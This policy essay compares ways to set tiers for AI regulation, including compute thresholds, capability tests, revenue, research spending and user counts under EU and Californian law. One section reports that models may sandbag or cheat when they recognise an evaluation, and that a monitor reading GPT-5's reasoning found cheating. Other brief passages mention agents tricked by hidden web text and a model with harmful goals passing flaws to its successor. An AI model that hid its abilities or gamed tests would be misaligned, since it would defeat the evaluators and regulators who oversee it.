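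Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training, the first long run on a large body of text, because later stages usually added about 1% to the total and at most about 14% in the language models they knew of. That assumption is out of date. Later training of Cursor's Composer 2 took three times as many operations as pre-training. At that ratio, a model pre-trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations would be well below the EU's threshold if only pre-training counted, but its total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ would be above it.

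Better training methods further weaken the link between compute and capability. In distillation, developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can transfer much of the stronger model's ability for a fraction of the compute. Larger training runs also don't always produce markedly better models. xAI's Grok 4 was pre-trained on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked its competitors' more efficient methods.

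The same operation count can also indicate different levels of capability in different kinds of model. As of mid-2025, Epoch AI had not identified any image generator trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, although image generators can produce convincing fakes. Regulators have sometimes set separate thresholds for this reason. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that a US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI sets the threshold for prohibiting certain deals at 10²⁵ operations, but at 10²⁴ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

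### Which models are above the thresholds

Few leading developers publish their training compute, so Epoch AI estimates it from a model's size, data or hardware where it has those details. Otherwise it estimates the compute from the model's scores on standard tests. It can't use test scores this way for reasoning models, because their scores depend partly on the compute they use when answering.

| Model | Epoch AI's estimate | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above California's 10²⁶? |
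|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| o1-mini | No figure | Probably not | Probably not |
| o1 | No figure | Probably | Unclear |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Unclear |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had estimated that 33 models were trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. It thought another 22 were below that level but couldn't rule out that they were above it. When it tested its method of estimating compute from test scores on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The plausible range for Claude Opus 4 is 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, so an outsider can't tell whether it would count as a frontier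 model in California.

Epoch AI identified Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The strongest models of 2026 are therefore almost certainly above the EU's threshold and probably above California's. Public evidence doesn't confirm that each of them exceeds California's threshold, because some developers have improved their models through better methods and later training instead of larger initial training runs.

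### How the EU counts

The AI Act refers to the cumulative computation used for training. A recital, one of the explanatory notes that precede the legal text, says this includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data, which is training material that another model writes. Heim and Koessler objected that recalculating the total for every modified version would be impractical. But the EU's choice now looks better than theirs because training after pre-training has grown.

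The compute used to generate synthetic training data can lift a model that is near the threshold above it. Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model used its own 400-billion-parameter model to generate 5 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating them takes 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Adding the 6.3 × 10²⁴ for training gives a total of 1.03 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold.

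In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) describes two ways to estimate compute. The architecture-based approach uses the model's design and data, as the formula above does. The hardware-based approach multiplies the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed they achieved, and the running time. For example, 16,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 65 days, perform about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

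That matches the estimate for the 400-billion-parameter model, so each method can be used to check the other. If a developer reported 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations but its hardware records showed 3.6 × 10²⁵, a regulator could ask what the chips had been used for the rest of the time. The developer might have a good explanation, such as experiments, a failed run or another model.

A developer that reaches the threshold must tell the Commission its estimate and how it calculated it, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The Commission still relies heavily on the developer's own account. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, examined the EU's rules and the US order and found no independent technical way to confirm that a reported figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed all its training runs. Compute is therefore harder to verify in practice than in principle.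 Cloud companies' billing records could help, but they wouldn't cover a developer that owns its chips or splits its work among several suppliers.

Under the guidelines, a change to a model is presumed significant if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Officials still judge each case individually, as the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge explains. If the original model has systemic risk, a company that passes the threshold takes on all the upper-tier duties, including notification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

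A relative test like this gets looser as the original model gets larger. If the original took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, another company could spend 9 × 10²⁵ on modifying it without triggering the presumption. That is nine times the compute at which the act presumes systemic risk in a new model. Officials could still find the change significant, but they would first have to learn about it and then show its effects.

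### Compute as a first filter

In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that compute thresholds were shortsighted. She said the relationship between compute and risk was unstable, and that capability depended partly on how people used a model after training. Heim and Koessler replied that she had misjudged the purpose of the thresholds. They wanted compute to serve as a first filter. A developer above the threshold would notify the government and test its model, and the results would determine which safeguards it needed. They considered a crude measure acceptable if it led only to fairly light duties.

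Later work has supported Hooker's factual claims and much of Heim and Koessler's policy position. Ansari's September paper describes four techniques, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, for building a highly capable model while staying below a training compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge an existing model, or use heavy computation when the model runs. The claim that compute is hard to game therefore now looks weak. Ansari still considers compute useful for initial screening, and Bommasani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025, when they advised legislators not to use it alone. Nobody has found another measure of capability that a developer can calculate before training begins.

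A filter can make a developer pay to test a harmless model, or it can let a dangerous model go untested. The second mistake is usually much worse, which is a reason to set the threshold low and keep the duties at that level light. Suppose screening tests cost $200,000 per model and a lower threshold brings in 50 more models. The extra tests would cost $10 million, which is worthwhile if together they have more than a one-in-1,000 chance of preventing a $10 billion disaster.

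Experts disagree about whether to raise or lower the EU's threshold. Erben and colleagues, cited in Ansari's April paper, recommended raising it to 10²⁶ and reviewing it periodically because training runs had grown so quickly. California's AB 1 would lower that state's threshold to 10²⁵. A higher threshold makes sense if crossing it brings expensive duties and most models above it are harmless. It makes less sense if the threshold serves as a filter, because better methods keep increasing what a developer can achieve with 10²⁵ operations.

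### Choosing what to test

Developers already use test results to choose precautions. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define capabilities that trigger stronger security and limits on release, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes. A law would need common definitions, because otherwise equally capable models could be in different tiers depending on which company built them.

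A single score for general ability makes models easy to rank. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which GPT-4 scored about 126 in 2023. In 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, with a plausible range of 159.3 to 165.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, with a range of 159.0 to 164.9. A legal threshold of 162 would separate these two models, even though the index can't reliably show which is better. A general score is also a poor guide to a particular danger, since a model could be excellent at law and useless at laboratory work.

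A disclosure duty about catastrophic risk is better based on tests of the abilities that could cause the catastrophe. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk suggests three: helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks without supervision, and evading control. The rule would have to specify the tasks, the tools the model gets, the number of attempts and the pass mark. For example, a model might trigger the duty if it can take over three of ten simulated company networks.

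A model's test result can depend on how many attempts it gets. A model that breaks into a network on 5% of its attempts will fail most single-attempt tests. If it gets 50 independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A real attacker can often keep trying, so a rule that allowed only one attempt per test would understate the danger.

### Who runs the tests

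The developer has the easiest access to its model and knows best how to get good results from it. But if a high score would bring more duties, the developer also has a reason not to draw out the model's best performance. An evaluator can lower a score without falsifying anything, for instance by giving the model poor tools or ending each attempt early.

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, works hard to avoid this. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first tries a model on a small set of tasks to find suitable supporting software and fix spurious failures. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, for about 1,000 attempts in all. People review attempts in which the model may have cheated. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks, which is manageable before a major release but difficult for every minor update.

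Outside evaluators can't test every model. METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without results. A law that relied on published scores would have missed all three. The companies METR tests, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also give it access and free computing credits for its work, and could make that work harder by withdrawing them.

Evaluators may see evidence that they can't publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the evaluators study how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but kept the right to remove non-public information. METR could publish its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose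 the removal, so readers at least know that some of the evidence behind the conclusions is missing. If such an assessment decided a company's legal duties, the regulator would need the full version.

Government bodies could do the testing instead. The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart have tested models before release, and the European Commission can now test models itself. A public evaluator doesn't depend on the companies' goodwill, but it has to compete with them for the few people able to do the work.

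### When a model recognises the test

Test results are useful only if the model behaves in the test much as it would elsewhere. A model that recognises an evaluation might hide an ability, perhaps because it has learned that developers restrict models that do well on dangerous tasks. This would keep a dangerous model out of the upper tier. A model might also cheat, for example by finding the stored answers, and the inflated score could put it in the upper tier even if it is harmless.

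Before GPT-5's release in 2025, METR tested whether the model was cheating or underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that another AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, but it also revealed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. METR warned that the approach would need considerable work as models improved. It relies on the written reasoning accurately reflecting what the model is doing, and on the developer answering truthfully.

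An evaluator can also give the model some extra training on the kind of task being tested, which Heim and Koessler recommend to bring out a model's full abilities. If a few hundred examples raise its score from 10% to 70%, the model probably had much of the ability already, and someone who stole its weights could bring it out too.

The law shouldn't give success and failure on a capability test the same weight. If a model completes a dangerous task and reviewers rule out cheating, they know it has the ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or it may have had poor tools or held back. A high score could therefore trigger duties immediately, while a low score could excuse the developer only until the next test or significant update.

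### How quickly a fixed score dates

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Length is measured by how long a skilled person would need, not how long the model takes. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

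For several years the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026). In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate the time horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the older rate.

Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. Legislators who wanted an upper tier for the few most capable models might set the threshold at 40 hours, a normal working week. If the trend continued, the leading developer would pass it in about two months, and a developer a year behind would pass it a year later. The longest time horizon could grow tenfold between one of California's yearly reviews and the next, before legislators had begun to debate a change.

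A tenfold increase in time horizon doesn't mean that a model is ten times as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for them. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

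The speed of the trend is also more certain than any single measurement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the differences between individual people, would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model measured at 20 hours might then have a true time horizon of about 9 or 46 hours.

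The uncertainty is greatest for the most capable models, because a test needs some tasks that they can't do. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range from 5.3 to 66. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the models could already do nearly all the tasks in the set. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours on that set were unreliable. If a law named a particular set of tasks, both the test and the law's threshold could therefore become obsolete as models improved.

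One alternative is to compare each model with its competitors. The EU's guidelines include a similar test of whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard rises as models improve, so a model can fall below it without becoming any safer. If a model can help an amateur make a pathogen in 2026, it can still do so in 2028, when much better models may exist. A moving standard suits duties meant to keep regulators informed about the newest models. For a specific danger, a fixed threshold is better, even if most new models eventually cross it.

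## Measuring market power and reach: revenue, spending and users

Market power and reach are easier to measure than capability because companies already keep records of their sales, spending and customers. But a carmaker earns most of its revenue from cars rather than AI, a laboratory can spend billions of dollars before it sells anything, and two companies can count users differently. The table applies three thresholds to four imaginary companies: California's $500 million in revenue, a proposed US threshold of $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research and development, and the EU's 45 million monthly users for the largest online services.

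| Company | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI research spending | Monthly EU users | Tests it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmaker with a small AI team | $50 billion | $40 million | 1 million | Revenue |
| Laboratory with investors but no product | $0 | $1.5 billion | 0 | Spending |
| Start-up running a chatbot on a rented model | $60 million | $10 million | 50 million | Users |
| Developer of a strong, freely downloadable model | $300 million | $400 million | Unknown | Perhaps none |

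### Revenue

Revenue is easier for an outsider to check than spending or user numbers. Listed companies publish audited accounts, and a private company that understated its sales to a regulator would risk contradicting its tax return and what it had told investors.

Revenue is only a rough guide to market power. A supermarket chain can earn $50 billion a year from customers who could easily shop elsewhere, while the only supplier of a model that reads a rare type of medical scan might earn $40 million from hospitals that have no alternative. Market share is a better guide, but it depends on how the market is defined. The owner of a popular AI coding assistant, for example, would prefer to define the market as all software for programmers, where the assistant's share is small.

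A revenue threshold also covers large firms that do little with AI, a problem Bommasani and colleagues warned about with general measures of company size. California mostly avoids this through its compute threshold, so the carmaker in the table would have no duties under SB 53. Regulators could also count only revenue from AI, as South Korea does in one of its tests for foreign companies, but that is harder to audit. If an office software package costs $30 a month with an AI assistant and $22 without, the AI revenue could be $8, or $30 if the customer bought the package for the assistant. A company near the threshold could also reduce its reported AI revenue by making the assistant free and charging more for the other software.

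A revenue test misses a laboratory that has no product. It can also greatly understate the current size of a fast-growing company if it uses the previous year's sales, as California's does. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026, for example, was about 14 times its revenue for the same period of 2025.

### Regulating the firm by what it spends

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose a test that would cover the laboratory. It applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The test counts only spending on work towards models that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people, so it would exclude a carmaker's spending on engines. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the figure as an illustration and say legislators could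 choose another amount or count only spending on computing power.

Their main reason for regulating firms is that models are hard to tell apart and getting harder. A compute rule has to specify whether a failed training run counts, whether a model that keeps learning while people use it is still in training, and whether a small new model is covered if a larger, covered one invented its design. Two states could answer these questions differently for the same model. If the duty applied to the firm, the developer could report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in any of its models, and report big decisions as they came up, without anyone having to decide whether an update amounted to a new model.

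Some dangers also come more from the company than from any one model. A rival state might steal a poorly guarded training method, or an employee the developer failed to vet might sabotage its safety systems. Models can also be riskier in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has it. They also point to teams of dozens or hundreds of small models, none of which would reach a compute threshold alone.

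They compare AI with medicine and banking. US law regulates drugs mainly product by product, and a pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something the company does later. A bank's products can suddenly become risky if its internal processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank as a whole. A widely used AI system is more like the bank's products, since its safety depends on continuous monitoring and on how the company responds to new attacks.

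Capability thresholds give developers an incentive to overlook dangers in their systems. A spending threshold also avoids this problem, because a developer that has spent more than $1 billion has the same duties whatever dangers it finds.

One of the two objections Ball and Ramakrishnan consider is that a developer could split itself up, for example by spreading $1.5 billion of research over three subsidiaries. They reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with such tricks. Banking law looks at which companies are under common control, and labour law can treat several companies as one employer. With only five to ten US firms at the frontier, an attempt to split one would also be easy to notice.

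That deals well with subsidiaries that share an owner, but less well with honest disagreements about accounting. Suppose a laboratory buys $2.4 billion of chips that last four years and uses half of them for research. If the law counts cash when the laboratory pays it, research spending is $1.2 billion in the first year. If the law spreads the cost over the chips' life, research spending is $300 million a year and the laboratory never reaches the threshold. Published accounts may not help, because they seldom separate research on general-purpose AI from other research. A spending test would need its own accounting rules and someone with access to the books.

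The other objection, which Ball and Ramakrishnan find more worrying, is that dangerous abilities could spread to models well behind the frontier, built by companies that spend far less. They reply that the largest developers would still pose their own risks and need special oversight. If only a manageable number of smaller firms built the dangerous models, a second firm-based regime could cover them. If anyone could build one, governments might consider strictly limiting who may possess them, but such limits would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan would spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure, but admit they have no very good answer to the wider problem.

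Bommasani and colleagues' warning about company size applies to only part of this proposal. A threshold based on AI research spending wouldn't cover a large firm that is only trying out AI, and unlike one based on headcount, it wouldn't treat OpenAI or Anthropic as small. It could still miss an efficient developer. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so a company that built one a year could stay below the $1 billion threshold. California's AB 1 would reduce this gap by setting the spending threshold at $100 million, alongside a compute threshold. Spending therefore seems a good basis for duties about security, internal use and company decision-making, but a poor way to find every dangerous model.

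### How the EU counts users

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, has the best-tested legal threshold for reach. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) explains that a platform or search engine is "very large" if it averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. That is about a tenth of the population. Services that the European Commission designates as very large have extra duties, including risk assessments, yearly independent audits, a public archive of advertisements and data access for researchers. Peers' *Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that smaller services have fewer duties, which national authorities enforce.

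Each company calculates its average number of users over six months and publishes it. The Commission can designate a service based on that figure or other information, and must end the designation once the service has stayed below 45 million users for a full year, according to the text of the act on legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*. A service that falls below the threshold for only a few months therefore keeps its duties.

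Anyone who sees a service's content counts as a user, or "active recipient", even without an account or a purchase. This makes a large difference for some services. The European Commission's list of designated services, updated in November 2026, gives LinkedIn 45.2 million logged-in users and 132.5 million visits by people who hadn't logged in. Adding the two figures could count the same person more than once, because one person might visit ten times or use both a phone and a laptop.

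The German fashion retailer Zalando challenged its designation under the EU's Digital Services Act over how to count its users. Zalando sells its own stock and also lets outside sellers use its site, and the act covers only the outside sellers' part. The Commission counted more than 83 million users, while Zalando claimed about 30 million, based on the value of outside sellers' sales. Zalando's method leaves out shoppers who look at outside sellers' products but buy only from Zalando.

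The EU's General Court sided with the Commission against Zalando (Court of Justice of the EU, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-348/23*, 2025). When Zalando and an outside seller offered the same product, both used one page, and shoppers learned who was selling it only after, for example, choosing a size. Since Zalando couldn't tell which users had seen outside sellers' information, the Commission could assume that all of them had. Zalando said it would appeal, RTÉ reported. Zalando still publishes two user figures, 74.5 million for its own retail business and 26.8 million for outside sellers' content.

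Under the ruling, a missing measurement counts against the company that could have made it. An AI law could apply the same rule to a word processor that mixes text from an AI model with ordinary spelling corrections. If its maker couldn't say which customers had seen the model's text, the regulator would count all its customers.

Amazon had itself reported more than 45 million users (Pingen, *GC*, 2025), so it instead argued that the threshold was unlawful. The General Court dismissed the case in November 2025, holding that marketplaces above the threshold could pose a risk to society. Amazon said it intended to appeal (Reuters, *EU court dismisses Amazon's request to scrap EU tech label*, 2025). If the judgment stands, EU legislators can treat size as a reason for extra duties without first showing that a particular company has caused harm.

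### Figures close to the threshold

The Commission's list includes several services at or just above the threshold of 45 million users. The pornography site XNXX is at exactly 45 million and the gaming platform Roblox is at 46.6 million, while the list gives Booking.com's figure only as "above 45". Most figures come from the companies, and the Commission reserves the right to question how they calculated them. It determined the figures for two other pornography sites, Pornhub and Stripchat, itself, so it clearly doesn't accept every company's count. That doesn't prove that a company lied, because two honest methods can give very different results.

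A reported figure is most suspicious when it falls slightly below the threshold. The messaging app Telegram put its EU users at 41 million in early 2024, and the Commission looked into the number. Telegram was still not on the list in November 2026, and the suspicion that it undercounted remains unconfirmed. ChatGPT's search feature had a similar count of 41.3 million users in the six months to March 2025, according to Search Engine Land, but OpenAI's next report gave 120.4 million. The earlier figure was probably low because the service was still growing fast. Regulators have to examine each such count individually, because there are too few services of this size to show whether reported figures cluster just below the threshold.

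A platform's time in the top tier can still have legal consequences after it leaves. The Commission designated Stripchat in December 2023 and ended the designation in May 2025, and the extra duties lapsed four months later. It opened proceedings against the site on the day it ended the designation and issued preliminary findings in March 2026. Stripchat's owner also continued its court challenge. The General Court found that the company still had an interest in a ruling, according to the case summary in InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026).

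### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties that follow, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. By early November the Commission had not published the decision itself.

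The act came into being before ChatGPT did and has no category for chatbots. Its definition of a search engine is a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and ChatGPT has done that since it gained web access. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" because it also answers many questions without searching. OpenAI reports only the users of the search feature:

| Six months ending | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
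|---|---|
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that these people are only some of ChatGPT's EU users. Someone who asks about a rash and gets an answer without a web search isn't counted, although the answer may matter more to them than a list of restaurants. The EU often counts only part of an app in this way. It designated WhatsApp based on the 51.7 million users of Channels, a feature for public posts, and left out private messaging.

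It is still unclear how much of the rest of ChatGPT the new duties cover. OpenAI must assess risks from its search service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could qualify as one. Even if it doesn't, they expect the risk assessment to cover how the underlying model chooses, ranks and cites sources. Outside researchers will be able to request data to study these risks.

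The designation was slow compared with ChatGPT's growth. OpenAI published the figure of 120.4 million in October 2025. The Commission aimed to finish its assessment by the end of March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (2026), but took five months longer. Within a year of OpenAI first reporting a figure above the threshold, the number of search users had grown by more than half. The extra duties will apply from about 15 months after that first report. Some of the delay came from deciding what kind of service ChatGPT was, and an AI law with its own definition of a chatbot could avoid that step.

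### Apple's five app stores

The EU's Digital Markets Act is closer to a test of market power. It regulates "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. The act presumes that a company is one if it meets three tests:

- It has yearly EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion.
- One of its services, such as an app store or browser, has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
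- The service has met those user figures in each of the last three years.

In 2023 Apple told the Commission that it ran five App Stores, one each for the iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple TV and Apple Watch, and that Safari was three browsers. If each had been counted separately, only the iPhone versions would have met the user threshold. The Commission treated the App Store as a single service, and Safari as a single service too, because each did the same job on every device. Apple went to court, and in July 2026 the General Court confirmed its status as a gatekeeper, as Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *EU-Gericht bestätigt Apples Status als digitaler Torwächter* (2026) reported.

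An AI company could attempt the same thing. Suppose an assistant has 40 million EU users on phones, 30 million on computers and 20 million in cars. If these count as three services, none reaches 45 million, but if they count as one, it has between 40 million and 90 million users, depending on how many people use it in more than one place. A law can prevent this by defining a service by what it does and requiring the company to count each person once. If the company couldn't identify duplicates, the regulator could use the higher figure, much as the Commission did with Zalando.

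A company can argue that it isn't a gatekeeper even though it meets the tests. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has taken that argument to the EU's highest court. In October 2026 the court's adviser, Advocate General Biondi, recommended dismissing the appeal and proposed that a company should have to show that it isn't a gatekeeper with a "high degree of plausibility". Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, notes that ByteDance wanted a lower standard, under which raising doubts would be enough. The opinion doesn't bind the court. The standard matters for any law that presumes a company's status from numbers, because a well-funded company can contest almost any classification if it only needs to raise doubts.

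The act doesn't list generative AI among the services it covers, but it lists search engines. Vermeulen and Lemoine therefore think OpenAI could one day become a gatekeeper, though the test is harder to meet than the one for large platforms.

### Weekly users, monthly users and questions asked

In September 2026 OpenAI said it had 1.2 billion weekly users. A month later Alphabet, Google's parent company, said its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. The two figures measure different things. Someone who uses a service once in a month counts as a monthly user but appears in only one of that month's weekly totals.

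Suppose 100 million people use an app every week and another 300 million use it once a month, spread evenly over four weeks. The app has 400 million monthly users but only 175 million weekly users, so a law with a threshold of 200 million "users" would cover it if the law counted by month but not if it counted by week. The law therefore has to state the period, the region and what counts as use. The period also matters when comparing companies. If OpenAI and Google count people in the same way, ChatGPT must have at least 1.2 billion monthly users and probably many more, so its lead over Gemini is larger than the published figures suggest.

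Even a consistent headcount is a poor measure of how much people use a service. ChatGPT search had 159.1 million monthly users on the Commission's list, about 44% of Google Search's 364 million. But OpenAI says that ChatGPT handles only about 20% as many search-like queries as Google, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because the first is for the EU and OpenAI didn't explain how it calculated the second, but they show how the choice of unit can change a company's apparent size. A headcount also doesn't rise when existing users rely on a service more, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task over time.

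### Users whom the developer never sees

When a model runs inside another company's product, the developer can usually count the requests it receives but not the people behind them. Suppose three apps run on the same model and each has 20 million users. The model could reach as few as 20 million people, if the same people use all three apps, or as many as 60 million, if nobody uses more than one. Each app company knows only its own users, so none of them can work out the overlap alone.

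Counting business customers instead, as the EU's AI Act does in one of its tests, is easier but can misrepresent a model's reach. A model with 10,000 florists as customers would meet that test, while one whose only customer makes a billion phones would not. Regulators would learn more if app companies above a certain size had to report which models they use and how many users they have, because the regulator could then estimate each model's total reach. For Siri, Apple would report its user numbers to the regulator and Google would learn only whether Gemini had crossed the threshold, so neither would have to give the other its customer data.

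Models that anyone can download are harder to track. Bommasani and colleagues note that developers may not know how others use such models and that governments may need other ways to monitor the market. Download counts are a poor measure of reach. A programmer's automated tests might download a model 1,000 times, while a company might download it once and serve 5 million customers. Large hosting companies could report how much computation their customers use to run each popular model. These reports would miss anyone who runs a model on their own machines, so any estimate of an open model's reach should be given as a wide range.

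A model that only its developer uses has almost no users but can affect many people. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model to trade on financial markets. They also describe a model with harmful goals that helps to build later models or monitors the company's security. If that model passed a flaw to its successor and the company released the successor to 500 million people, the harm would have begun when the original model had almost no users. Instead of counting an internal model's users, a regulator would do better to ask what the model can change without a person's approval, such as the code of the next model or the settings that keep it off the internet. Spending and compute thresholds can cover such a developer from the start.

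### Dependence and high-stakes use

A user count gives equal weight to someone who wants a poem and someone who wants a diagnosis. It also leaves out people who are affected by a system but don't use it. A recipe app with 50 million monthly users might give dangerous advice to one in 10 million of them each month, or five people. A welfare office's system might have only 300 users, the officials who process claims. If it handles 100,000 claims a month and wrongly rejects 1% of them, 1,000 people a month lose money they were entitled to. A threshold based on user numbers would cover the recipe app but exempt the welfare system, because the claimants don't count as users.

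Bommasani and colleagues similarly say that impact depends on the type of use as well as the amount, and they name employment, education, housing, health and criminal justice. A law could count the people a system helps make decisions about in these areas, and set a much lower threshold for them than for ordinary users. This figure would be easy to collect, because the welfare office already knows how many claims it handles.

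Dependence concerns what happens when a service stops or changes. Users of a chatbot that writes birthday poems lose very little if it fails for a day, but if 200 hospitals use one model to sort urgent cases and none has a replacement ready, people could die. Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that an attack that works on one model, such as hidden text on a web page that tricks AI agents, could disrupt many businesses at once because they all rely on that model.

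US banking law addresses a similar problem by labeling banks with at least $250 billion in assets "systemically important". AI companies have no equivalent balance-sheet figure that shows who relies on them. A regulator could instead ask large suppliers how many hospitals, banks and public agencies they serve, and ask a sample of those customers how long it would take them to switch. A supplier whose customers could switch in an afternoon has less power over them than one whose customers would need a year, even if both have the same revenue and number of users.

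## Setting the tiers and guarding them against evasion

American companies stayed below the securities thresholds because they controlled the numbers that determined their duties, needed a low number on only one day a year, and had a lot to gain. The drafters of an AI law can prevent much of this, but most of the safeguards require staff or time, or reduce certainty. The drafters also need to decide what the duty is for before they set a threshold, because a sensible threshold depends on that purpose.

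### Five developers to sort

The five companies below are invented, and they illustrate the choice at each step.

| Company | Operations in largest training run | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI research spending | Monthly EU users | Dangerous abilities that a good test would find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant Lab | 5 × 10²⁶ | $30 billion | $12 billion | 200 million | Cyberattacks, biological weapons |
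| Small Lab | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | $90 million | $300 million | 2 million | Cyberattacks |
| Chat App | None | $80 million | $10 million | 60 million | None of its own |
| Open Lab | 8 × 10²⁴ | $40 million | $60 million | Unknown | Cyberattacks |
| Stealth Lab | 3 × 10²⁶ | $0 | $1.5 billion | 0 | Cyberattacks, evading control |

Chat App runs a text-only assistant on a rented model, and people ask it about homework, money and their health. Open Lab trained its model partly on the outputs of a stronger one, so it is more capable than one would expect from its training compute. Anyone can download the model. Stealth Lab has no product and uses its model only for its own research.

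Under California's SB 53, Giant Lab is in the upper tier. Small Lab and Stealth Lab pass the compute test but not the revenue test, so they are in the lower tier. Stealth Lab has very few duties, because a developer must publish a transparency report only when it releases a model. Stealth Lab still has to report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. Chat App and Open Lab have no duties under SB 53.

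The EU's AI Act puts Giant Lab and Small Lab in its upper tier. Open Lab is in the lower tier and, because of its open licence, needs only a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. Chat App must tell people they are talking to an AI system. It has enough users for the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, but that act covers platforms and search engines, and Chat App neither hosts users' posts nor searches the web. Stealth Lab probably has no duties, because the AI Act covers models that companies put on the EU market, and purely internal use generally doesn't count.

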